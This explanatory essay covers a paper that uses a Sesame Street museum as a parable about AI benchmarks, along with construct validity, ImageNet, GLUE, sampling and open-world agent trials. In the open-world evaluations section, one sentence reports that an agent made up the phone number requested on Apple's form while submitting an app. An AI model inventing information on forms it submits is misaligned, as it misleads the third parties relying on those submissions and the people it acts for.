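# The Everything in the Whole Wide World Museum: a parable about AI benchmarks

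## What happens in Grover's museum, and what does the paper take from it?

The Everything in the Whole Wide World Museum is a fictional museum in a 1974 Sesame Street picture book. Raji, Bender and colleagues turned it into a parable about artificial intelligence (AI) research in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). Researchers measure AI mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that a research community shares to compare systems. Some benchmarks have a reputation that goes well beyond their contents, so a record score on labelled photographs passes for progress in "visual understanding". Raji, Bender and colleagues used the museum to argue that no benchmark can support a claim that broad.

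### The story

Norman Stiles and Daniel Wilcox wrote the book, and Joe Mathieu illustrated it. Its hero, the Muppet monster Grover, speaks directly to the reader in word balloons, according to Muppet Wiki's *Grover and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Museum*. Grover visits a museum that supposedly shows everything in the whole wide world, with one category in each room.

The museum's categories follow no plan. One room holds things you find on a wall, another holds things that can tickle you, and a third holds only carrots. The Tall Hall holds anything tall. A library's catalogue entry for *Grover and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Museum* (Stiles, Wilcox and Mathieu, 1974) also lists "The Long Thin Things You Can Write With Room". The categories overlap, since something tall that tickles would belong in two rooms, and they leave out most things in the world.

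*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* retells a scene in which Grover moves a rock between the hall for light things and the hall for heavy things. The rock weighs the same in both halls, but whether it counts as heavy depends on who is lifting it and what else is in the room.

By the end, Grover has seen a great deal but not everything, and he asks, "Where did they put everything else?" He then opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside, so the museum's claim to hold everything is true only if the outside world counts as its last room.

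### How a picture book got into a conference paper

Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had loved the book as a child. She said in TechTalks' *Why we must rethink AI benchmarks* (December 2021) that she remembered it in an early meeting of the research group, as they discussed how people treat benchmarks as fully representative of the world. Her co-authors did not know the story, but they took to the metaphor, especially the lead author, Inioluwa Deborah Raji. The other co-authors were Amandalynne Paullada, also at the University of Washington, and Emily Denton and Alex Hanna, both then at Google Research.

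An early version appeared on 11 December 2020 at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. The schedule of NeurIPS's *ML Retrospectives, Surveys & Meta-Analyses (ML-RSA)* (2020) lists it in the poster session under Raji's name, and there is a recorded talk. The group posted the full paper, which argues against "general" benchmarks, on 26 November 2021. NeurIPS accepted it for the Datasets and Benchmarks track, which opened that year, and published it in the track's first volume.

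### What the paper claims

Raji and colleagues compare the museum to any benchmark that people present as a measure of progress towards general ability in tasks as vague as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". They argue that such a benchmark measures this progress as badly as the museum represents the whole wide world, because both are "inherently specific, finite and contextual".

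The story illustrates each of those words. The Carrot Room is very specific, the corridor of rooms ends, and the rock is heavy or light depending on the context. Likewise, a benchmark contains a particular set of photographs, it has a last item, and a particular group of people decided which answers count as right.

This is a stronger claim than saying that the benchmarks of 2021 were too small or careless. A museum with ten times as many rooms would still leave most of the world outside. The authors write that "the imagined artifact of the 'general' benchmark does not actually exist", and that data-defined benchmarks cannot adequately measure general-purpose capabilities. The claim covers benchmarks nobody has built yet, so faults in two particular datasets, however bad, would not be enough to prove it.

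The authors also limit their claim. "We do not deny the utility of such benchmarks", they write; they object to how the benchmarks are framed. They do not dispute that a laboratory can use a benchmark to find out which of two programs labels a given set of photographs more accurately. They also confine their argument to benchmarks made of data, and mostly leave aside demonstrations in which a system plays a game such as chess or Go.

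The paper also sets aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), the long-standing goal of a machine with the flexibility of a human mind. It addresses what it calls a logically prior issue, the claim that a single capability, such as vision or language, can be general regardless of where it is used. Whatever one thinks about the prospects for AGI, one can still ask whether a score of 90 on a language benchmark means that a system understands language.

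Some readers nevertheless took the paper to be about AGI. Meredith Martin, who directs Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, heard Bender present the work in March 2022. In *AI off the Rails*, Martin (2022) described the generality that benchmarks are supposed to measure as progress towards "a human-like 'artificial general intelligence'", and identified the generality at stake for the people building these systems with the decades-old goal of AGI. This misreads the paper's argument, but the mistake is understandable because the people the paper criticises often conflated the generality claimed for benchmarks with AGI. TechTalks notes that when Microsoft announced in January 2021 that its DeBERTa model had beaten the human score on a language benchmark, the company conceded that the model did not understand language at a human level but still called the result "an important milestone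 toward general AI".

### ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE

The benchmark in Microsoft's announcement was SuperGLUE, which the paper discusses together with its predecessor GLUE and the image benchmark ImageNet. In these benchmarks, a task is a mapping from inputs to outputs. People can specify it with a description ("name the main object in the photograph") or with a set of examples, such as photographs paired with their correct labels. A metric summarizes a system's performance as a single number, and the system with the best number is called the "state of the art".

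ImageNet, which dates from 2009, consists of millions of photographs from the internet, each labelled with the object it shows. Raji and colleagues say it had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular benchmarks of its day. Researchers usually report results on a version with 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the system's best guess is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the system's five best guesses, which helps when a photograph shows both a dog and a sofa. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, later described it as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects", an ambition that recalls Grover's museum.

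GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine tasks in English. In one, the system judges whether a sentence is grammatical; in another, whether a film review is favourable; in several, whether one sentence follows from another. Each task has its own metric, often accuracy, and the headline score is the average across tasks. SuperGLUE, from 2019, has eight harder tasks and is scored the same way. Both are based on the idea that a person who knows English can use it for any job that involves English, whereas most language software of the time could do only one job. Raji and colleagues grant that a test of whether learning on one task carries over to others could, in principle, measure "a specific and potentially well-defined kind of generalizability". But they reject the inference from there to language understanding as such, and they think the tasks were chosen more for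 convenience than on the basis of any theory of language.

### Where benchmarks came from

Alongside the parable, the paper makes a historical argument that benchmarks were introduced to curb exaggerated claims. Liberman tells this history in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech recognition work. In 1966 a committee under John R. Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later Pierce published a letter about speech recognition that did even more damage. He wrote that the field relied on glamour and deceit. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment" because researchers built elaborate systems that did very little and learned nothing definite from them.

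Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, answered this by having his group compare rival algorithms on fixed training and test material, using a metric that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, made whole research groups compete in this way. Many of them complained that it was like going back to kindergarten. But small improvements accumulated year after year, and funders could see them and kept providing money.

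This way of working became the Common Task Framework. It needs a public set of training examples with correct answers, competitors who all try to learn the same rule from them, and a referee who scores the entries. Raji and colleagues trace modern benchmarks back to it, but both the preprint and the published version misname its critic, John R. Pierce, as "Wendell Pierce", who is an American actor.

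The framework grew up around narrow jobs such as speech recognition, where there is little doubt about what the machine should do. It transcribes speech, and the referee counts the wrong words. One can then check whether the test resembles the job. According to Raji and colleagues, "general" benchmarks keep the competitors and the referee but measure only performance in the abstract, with no job to compare the test against. The framework was supposed to protect the field from glamour and deceit, but without that check it can produce both.

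This history seems right, but it shows only that the framework was designed for narrow tasks, not that it must fail on broad ones. Pierce's own record is a reason for caution. He held that a general "phonetic typewriter" was impossible unless the machine had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. By 2010, Liberman could report that speech recognition was quite workable in many applications, without any major breakthrough, thanks to decades of the kind of scorekeeping that Jelinek had begun.

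### What "construct validity" means

The paper argues that general benchmarks lack construct validity, a term from psychology. A committee of the American Psychological Association coined it in the early 1950s, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and intelligence are both constructs. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so testers have to infer it from results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a language model's capability as a construct too, because nobody can measure it the way they measure a person's height.

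In a driving test, the examiner has perhaps forty minutes and one route through town to judge whether the candidate is a competent driver.

Content validity is how fully a test's items cover what the tester wants to measure. Cronbach and Meehl's method is to define a universe of possible items and sample from it systematically. For a driving test, that would mean listing the situations drivers meet, including motorways, ice and darkness, and sampling from the list. If an examiner instead picks a route because it starts outside the office, the test has poor content validity.

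Criterion validity is how well a test's results agree with an outside standard. The licensing authority could compare its test results with the number of crashes the candidates had over the next three years, or with an experienced instructor's ratings of them from the same week as the test.

Testers turn to construct validity when no list of situations and no outside standard seems fully adequate. Crash records don't quite measure competence, since a timid driver who hardly ever leaves home will have a clean record. The tester then has to ask whether the marks reflect competence, steady nerves, or knowledge of the streets around the test centre. These explanations predict different things. If local knowledge explains the marks, the same candidates should do much worse in a strange town, and the authority can test this by sending them to one.

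Cronbach and Meehl work through an invented case of this kind. Scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That could mean that the test measures proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find a correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and almost none with social class or career aims. Together, these high and low correlations make anxiety the better explanation, though no single one proves it.

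Cronbach and Meehl do not require a precise concept at the outset. Their example is temperature, which began as the vague observation that some things feel hotter than others. People came to trust the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. It then turned out to be far more consistent than touch, and physicists eventually had a theory that explained why. "Language understanding" is also vague, but on their account that is a normal starting point for measurement, so vagueness alone is not enough to reject GLUE.

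Raji and colleagues use the term "construct validity" more loosely than Cronbach and Meehl. For them it concerns how well an experimental setting relates to a research claim or, in machine learning, how well a dataset and its metrics represent a task. They also describe it as how well "constructed" the setting is, which is a different sense of the word. In practice their version is close to content validity, which is checked by seeing whether the benchmark's contents cover what its name implies. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* therefore concentrates on where the tasks and pictures came from. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which covers language-model benchmarks, treats content validity as one consideration among several. Another is whether scores correlate with tests of similar abilities and only with those. A benchmark could have poor content validity and still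 show the right correlations, just as a driving test held entirely in a car park might still identify the people who later crash.

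## Why do the authors reject ImageNet and GLUE as tests of general ability, and what would they use instead?

Raji and colleagues argue that the builders of "general" benchmarks chose the tasks arbitrarily, that the data reflect an unstated context, and that researchers and companies read too much into the scores. These criticisms are mostly sound, although several supporting details are wrong.

### Arbitrary tasks

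Raji and colleagues find that the makers of ImageNet and GLUE used convenience sampling, which means they chose test items because they were easy to obtain, not because they represented a defined domain. One would expect the makers of a real test of general ability to choose its tasks systematically, or from some theory of that ability.

ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning that other researchers had compiled for a different purpose. The categories range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". Nobody gave much thought to which words made sensible labels for photographs, and critics later found derogatory terms among the categories for people. When ImageNet's makers did discuss their choice of categories, their main concern was consistency with an earlier benchmark called PASCAL.

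Raji and colleagues write that GLUE's makers informally surveyed colleagues, received 30 proposals, and filtered them for "licensing issues, complex formats, and insufficient headroom", but this is the history of SuperGLUE. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) describe a public call that brought in about 30 proposals. They dropped many for those three reasons, tried the rest on a language model and on people, and kept the tasks that people could do and the model could not. For GLUE's nine tasks, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, reused existing datasets because researchers had "implicitly agreed upon" them as challenging and interesting.

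The correction does little to strengthen the case for either benchmark, since neither team began with an account of what understanding a language consists of. SuperGLUE's makers did select tasks systematically, but largely for difficulty. Tasks chosen that way are not necessarily representative of language understanding, just as a driving test made up only of the manoeuvres that last year's candidates failed would not necessarily be representative of driving.

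A more serious complaint is that GLUE mixes two kinds of knowledge. Linguistic competence is knowing how a language works, such as what "not" does to a sentence. World knowledge is everything else a reader brings to the text. In one GLUE item, the system must decide whether "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird". A reader can tell that it does not from "never" and "not" alone. In another, the system must work out who was hungry in "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry". The grammar allows either woman, but readers pick Joan because they know that people give food to someone who is hungry.

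Linguistic knowledge is fairly self-contained, so a system that can handle two negatives in a sentence about hummingbirds can probably handle them in a sentence about tax returns. World knowledge is open-ended, and a system that can explain why people hand out candy may be unable to explain why landlords keep deposits. A finite list of test items might cover English negation quite well, but it cannot cover all knowledge of the world. A score averaged over both kinds of item also hides which kind the system got wrong.

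Raji and colleagues accept that understanding language needs both logic and world knowledge. They object to combining the two into one score and comparing that score with the human ability to understand language. Their evidence is a sentence about GLUE's diagnostic set, a small extra collection of test items. This is an odd choice because GLUE's makers labelled every item in that set by the kind of knowledge it needs and reported results for logic and world knowledge separately. The objection fits GLUE's nine main tasks better.

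### Unstated context

The right label for a photograph can depend on where it was taken, just as the rock in Grover's museum is heavy or light depending on its surroundings. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) tried to find the country of origin of ImageNet's 14 million images, but succeeded for only some of them. Of those, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

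Raji and colleagues cite this study but give India's share as 1.2%, apparently by swapping the digits. They also report that over 60% of ImageNet came from a few countries in North America and Europe, but that figure is for a different dataset, Open Images. These errors make little difference to the argument, because the correct figures still show that two countries with more than a third of the world's people supplied about 3% of the photographs.

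To see whether the imbalance mattered, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures from communities they identified with that matched various labels. A program trained on ImageNet tended to mistake their bridegrooms for chain mail, a kind of armour. A high score on ImageNet's own test photographs would not have revealed this problem, because those photographs have the same skew as the training ones. For some labels, such as "infielder" and "Captain America", participants struggled to find a local picture. Some categories, however, showed similar results across countries.

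GLUE is also entirely in English, and each item is a sentence or a pair of sentences. Two of its nine tasks use single sentences, three test similarity and paraphrase (Raji and colleagues count two), and four test inference. These tasks cover a small part of what people do with language.

The accusation that the benchmarks' politics remain "undiscussed and hidden" is partly unfair to GLUE, whose makers acknowledged several of these limits. In workshop slides titled *GLUE*, Bowman, Wang and colleagues put English-only data first in their list of limitations. They also warned that models would pick up biases from the training data and might score better because of them. But GLUE's name refers to general language understanding without mentioning English, and far more people see the name than the slides.

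### Misused scores

The third criticism is about how people use benchmark scores. Raji and colleagues borrow an example from Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Machine-learning researchers had competed for years on a few standard datasets, including one on irises and one on mushrooms. In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Wagstaff pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone about to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more. The two percentages have "the same range, but not the same meaning", so averaging them isn't useful. Of 148 papers with experiments at a leading conference in 2011, she found only one that interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from.

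GLUE's headline score averages task scores that aren't comparable. The grammaticality task uses a correlation, on which guessing scores 0, but the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question uses accuracy, on which guessing scores 50 out of 100. A score of 50 is therefore respectable on the first task and no better than guessing on the second, but it counts the same in the average. Wang and colleagues wrote that they kept equal weights for SuperGLUE because they lacked a fair criterion for choosing others.

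By July 2019, about a year after GLUE's release, the best system had scored 88.4, compared with 87.1 for non-expert humans. On the diagnostic set, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, performance was only 0.42, compared with 0.80 for a group of six language researchers. This contrast is probably the best single piece of evidence for the third charge. GLUE's own makers published it and concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress, although much remained to be done towards its goals.

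Other people were less careful. Microsoft announced a SuperGLUE score of 89.9, against a human score of 89.8, as a "milestone toward general AI." A combination of several models reached 90.3. Raji and colleagues quote the announcement but leave out Microsoft's caveat. Their clearer example is Baidu, a Chinese technology company that cheated on ImageNet to inflate its marketing claims.

Raji and colleagues also blame leaderboards for rewarding small gains over hypotheses and for steering whole fields. They note that in the 1960s, chess led AI researchers to focus on deep tree search at the expense of other approaches. ImageNet and GLUE similarly encouraged very large models trained on very large datasets. But a poor measure of general ability can still lead a field to methods that work. Raji and colleagues themselves say that the deep-learning movement would have been impossible without ImageNet,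 and that GLUE provided the first demonstration of what the language model BERT could do.

### Why not add more rooms?

Raji and colleagues reject the idea of fixing the benchmarks by adding more items, such as Indian weddings to ImageNet or a few dozen languages to GLUE. They write that the solution to the museum's problem "is not to add more rooms". Some of their reasons are practical. For example, ImageNet's makers had already found that its size limited how much labelling people could do by hand. The main reason is that somebody has to choose the extra items too, at a particular time and from a particular point of view, and the enlarged collection is still finite.

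SuperGLUE, for example, added longer passages, question answering and a task about what pronouns refer to, all of which GLUE's sentence-pair format had excluded or distorted. It still left out medical notes, scientific papers and every language but English, and a model beat the human score within two years.

This argument shows that every dataset leaves something out, but a dataset might still measure a broad ability, depending on how the testers choose what to include.

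### Surveying instead of racing

A benchmark was originally a mark on a building that showed surveyors where to set up a bench, the level support for their measuring rod. Raji and colleagues point out that surveyors used these marks to learn the shape of the land, not to see who had walked furthest along a trail. They recommend using benchmarks only for concrete, well-scoped tasks. For anything broader, they suggest a set of methods that work more like surveying.

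Most test sets are samples from a larger body of data, so they contain few rare cases. The builder of a test suite instead lists the kinds of case to cover and then writes items for each. Raji and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that GLUE's diagnostic set is a test suite. It has 550 sentence pairs covering at least 33 linguistic phenomena. Wang and colleagues found that one early system scored 85 out of 100 on sentences with words such as "all", where spotting the word is often enough. The same system scored −26, worse than guessing, on sentences whose meaning depends on what a phrase restricts. The diagnostic results did not count towards the leaderboard.

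An audit uses a test set balanced across groups of people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited face-analysis software this way in 2018 and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. Adversarial testing uses pairs of nearly identical items to find where a system starts to fail. A program that rates film reviews might get "charming" right and "anything but charming" wrong, which would suggest it is reacting to single words.

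Other methods start from a system's outputs. In error analysis, researchers look for patterns in the system's mistakes. They might find that a translation program often drops the word "not", which ruins the meaning but barely changes the program's score on the usual metrics. Disaggregated analysis breaks one score down by group, as Shankar and colleagues did when they compared results for bridegrooms from the United States with results for bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan. Counterfactual analysis changes one detail of the input. A tester could replace "Christian" with "Muslim" in an online comment and see whether a moderation program changes its decision.

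Ablation means removing parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes, by analogy with experiments in biology. In a small example from the GLUE paper, the best baseline scored 70.0. It scored 67.7 without attention, a mechanism that relates the words of one sentence to those of the other, and 65.6 without ELMo, a set of word representations learned beforehand from a large body of text. Finally, researchers can measure properties other than accuracy, such as energy use, memory, and stability when the training data change. Microsoft did a little of this by pointing out that its model, with 1.5 billion parameters, took much less energy to train and maintain than a Google model with 11 billion.

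These methods do not produce a winner, which Raji and colleagues consider an advantage. It is also a drawback, because someone who has to choose between two systems, or judge how capable AI has become overall, gets a long list of strengths and weaknesses with no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

### What a list of failures cannot show

Samuel Bowman, who helped build GLUE and SuperGLUE, raised an objection that applies to the adversarial part of this programme. A model that answers 999 of every 1,000 questions correctly will score zero on a test made up only of the questions it gets wrong. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, concluded that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability. Careful people also sometimes disagree with the majority answer, so the same procedure could produce a test on which a competent human scores zero.

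He names other papers, including one that Bender co-wrote, and Raji and colleagues thank him for comments on their drafts. His objection also doesn't apply to most of their methods, such as a test suite whose items were written before their writers saw any system fail, or an audit balanced by design. They recommend adversarial tests for finding where a system fails, which is legitimate. But citing those failures as proof that the system understands nothing is as bad an inference as reading general intelligence into a SuperGLUE score.

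Bowman also complains that researchers keep citing models' failures after newer models have improved. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that automatically adding text to reading-comprehension passages could fool the best systems of the day, though not people. By 2019 newer models had halved the error rate, but authors kept citing the original result as if it described current systems. Of ten papers analysing language models that Bowman sampled from a 2021 conference, none covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. On SuperGLUE's Winograd task, which asks what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 96%.

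He thinks this kind of understatement is dangerous as well as inaccurate. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who insist it can't work, and may then ignore their correct warnings that the system does harm.

### Open-world evaluations

By 2026 the best AI systems were agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and question-and-answer benchmarks measured little of what they could do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, cite the museum paper when they argue that benchmark scores are imperfect proxies for the abilities that decision-makers care about. They add that benchmarks can also make systems look worse than they are, a problem the museum paper largely neglects. For example, an agent may fail a task because a website requires users to prove that they are human.

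They propose complementing benchmarks by giving an agent one long, messy task in a real setting. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers then read its logs. In the first trial, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but the agent was at fault only once, when it lost track of some login details. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

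A pass mark would not have shown the most interesting findings. The agent made up the phone number requested on Apple's form, and Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing. The agent also found, without prompting, a cheaper way to check on the review, which cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3.

This is close to the concrete, contextualized testing that Raji and colleagues asked for, but it lacks most of the strengths of benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues concede that such trials are hard to reproduce and cannot cleanly rank models. One success also shows that an agent can do something but not how often it will. Kapoor and colleagues first recommend stating exactly what ability a trial measures and what can be concluded from a success, which GLUE's users seldom did.

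Much of the same team then tested a less clearly defined ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both write-ups. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of one budget unspent. The original authors knew they were reviewing a machine's work and may have preferred their own approach. The study also covers only two cases, and Bowman's warning applies here too, since results for the agents of mid-2026 may not hold for their successors.

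## Can a finite test measure an open-ended ability?

The museum fails because it claims to contain everything, whereas a benchmark only has to measure an ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* does not lay out its argument step by step, but a fair reconstruction is:

1. A benchmark contains a finite set of items, which particular people chose at a particular time.
2. A general ability, such as understanding language, covers an open-ended range of tasks and settings.
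3. A score measures an ability only if the items represent the range of tasks that the ability covers.
4. No finite set of items can represent an open-ended range of tasks.
5. Therefore, no benchmark score measures a general ability.

The first premise is true of any dataset, and the second is roughly what people mean by "general". The third is debatable, as the car-park driving test suggests, but it is a reasonable default. The argument relies most on the fourth, which is false as stated.

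### The polling objection

A poll of 1,000 people can measure public opinion well in a country of 80 million. If half the country supports a policy, the poll will usually come within about 3 percentage points of that figure, and the margin would be practically the same for a country ten times as large.

The same statistics apply to benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which a model's score estimates how it would do on an unlimited supply of similar items. The model must be independent of the test items, so nobody may train it on them. The items must be independent random draws from one source, and there must be enough of them. The source doesn't have to be finite, so an open-ended range of tasks is not an obstacle in itself, provided that somebody can draw from it at random.

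The comparison with polling fails here because a pollster can work from an electoral register, but nobody has a register of everything people do with language, or even a rule for what counts as one entry. Translating contracts could count as one task, or as a separate task for each pair of languages. An AI company could randomly sample the requests its chatbot received last month, which are a well-defined population. But that would measure how well the chatbot serves its current users, who probably don't ask for many things they know it can't do.

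The fourth premise should therefore be that, without a defined population and random draws from it, a high score gives no statistical reason to expect the same success across the whole range. This revised premise is true, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that sampling theory cannot justify a general benchmark, which leaves open whether something else can.

### How wrong a large benchmark can be

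Suppose a benchmark draws its items at random from a source that covers 60% of real tasks, and two systems perform as follows.

| | Share of real tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the source covers | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| All other tasks | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Benchmark score | | 90% | 80% |
| True success rate | | 66% | 72% |

System A's true rate is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66, and System B's is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72. The benchmark overstates A's rate by 24 points and ranks A above B, the better system.

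With 1,000 items, A's score has a sampling margin of about 1.9 points either way. With 100,000 items from the same source, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points, but the 24-point error and the reversed ranking remain. This is the strongest argument against the call to "add more rooms". More items can correct the error and the ranking only if they come from the missing 40%, and the builders may not know what is in it.

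The example also assumes that we know what share of real tasks the source covers. If the share were 80%, the true rates would be 78% and 76%, and A would be the better system. At 75% the two would tie, and below that B would be better. A benchmark has no true average to match until someone decides how to weight the tasks, and a lawyer and a radiologist might weight them differently. They could agree about every result and still disagree about which system is better in general.

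But the ranking reverses only if the two systems have fairly different strengths. At 60% coverage, if A leads by 10 points on the covered tasks, B must lead by more than 15 points on the missing ones to be better overall. If systems that do better on the covered tasks usually do better on the rest, the benchmark could rank them correctly even though both scores are wrong. Researchers have tested this at length on ImageNet.

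### When scores fall but rankings hold

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt ImageNet's test set as faithfully as they could. They kept the 1,000 categories, took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under similar instructions. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new photographs, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could explain about one point of the drop.

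Most of the drop seems to come from how the researchers used workers' votes to select photographs. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who said it showed the category. This share averaged 73% in the main new test set, close to the 71% they measured for the original, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. In a second new set, made up of the photographs with the highest shares (93% on average), accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. The researchers had checked the labels in both new sets by hand. The selection method, which few readers of a leaderboard would know about, therefore moved scores by 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and its near equivalents.

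In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) found a related effect when they recreated ImageNet by searching captions alone. Models trained on the original ImageNet did significantly worse on the recreated version. They argue that choosing pictures by looking at them, as ImageNet's creators did, favours stereotypical ones.

But the order of the models hardly changed in Recht and colleagues' experiment. The top model on the old test set came third on the new one, and AlexNet came 64th on both. Each extra point on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had merely tuned their models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most, so the results are evidence against that explanation.

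Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model of how this could happen. Every photograph has a difficulty, and every system has a single skill level, s. The chance of a correct label rises with skill and falls with difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a system's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers everyone's accuracy, but a system with a larger s always stays ahead. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation. It also suggests when rankings should fail. No single skill level can describe both System A and System B, because A is better at one kind of task and B at the other.

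Their experiment changed as little as possible, whereas *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) kept only ImageNet's scale of 1,000 categories with about 1,000 pictures each. Its categories, such as "cleats", do not appear in ImageNet. Software picked the pictures from a huge web crawl by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new dataset, giving each the same tuning budget so that they could not nudge the results towards ImageNet's order. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order, and their improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets correlated at 0.99.

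This result suggests that researchers would have picked the same designs if they had competed on a very different set of pictures. It does not show whether a model trained on ImageNet can recognise anything new, because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design on those pictures. They also warn against extending their result, which concerns rankings, to the use of scores as measures of capability.

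Both datasets also consist of pictures from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained 19 ImageNet models on six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes. These included retinal scans, diseased cassava leaves and animals caught by camera traps. Among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, ten extra points on ImageNet were associated with about three more points on images of human proteins, one more on the camera-trap images, and half a point or less on each of the other four datasets.

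For the satellite images, this may be because the models were already scoring around 98% or 99% and had little room to improve. That doesn't explain the retinal scans, where extra training data and altered copies of the images improved the results but newer designs did not.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better at classifying images much more strongly than claims about how good any model is. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that these claims are also limited to the kind of pictures people post online. That range is far wider than ImageNet's own photographs, and wider than the parable suggests, but much narrower than "visual understanding".

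### How builders of language benchmarks choose their items

ImageNet is unusually well studied. For language models, the best evidence about sampling comes from *Measuring what Matters*, for which 29 experts coded 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and AI screening narrowed 46,114 papers to 522, and the experts rejected another 77 by hand.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure. The coders judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning the thing measured, such as "harmlessness", had several possible definitions or no clear one.

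The sampling figures partly support the charge that benchmark builders choose items for convenience. Builders used convenience sampling in about four in ten cases, relying on it alone in 12.3% and combining it with other methods in another 27.0%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. But 55.2% at least partly used targeted sampling, in which builders map out a space of tasks and choose items to cover it. This is much better than taking whatever is available, though the result depends on how well they mapped the space.

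Convenient sources of test questions can mislead, as the review shows with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Some benchmarks reuse AIME questions, whose setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's score on those questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers, even if the benchmark included more years of the competition.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, even though the sampling margin is the easy part of the problem and takes one line of arithmetic in the worked example. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, but the standard was low enough to count authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better.

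These percentages are approximate. Two people independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.524 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This matters most for judgement calls, such as whether a definition is contested. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

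So the arbitrariness that Raji and colleagues found in ImageNet and GLUE is still common, but much of it is poor practice that benchmark builders could correct. The review recommends defining the task space before sampling from it, which is harder for an ability as broad as language understanding.

### Taking the domain from a theory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten areas derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that sorts human mental abilities into broad groups based on more than a century of test results. The areas include reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each is worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and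 writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories.

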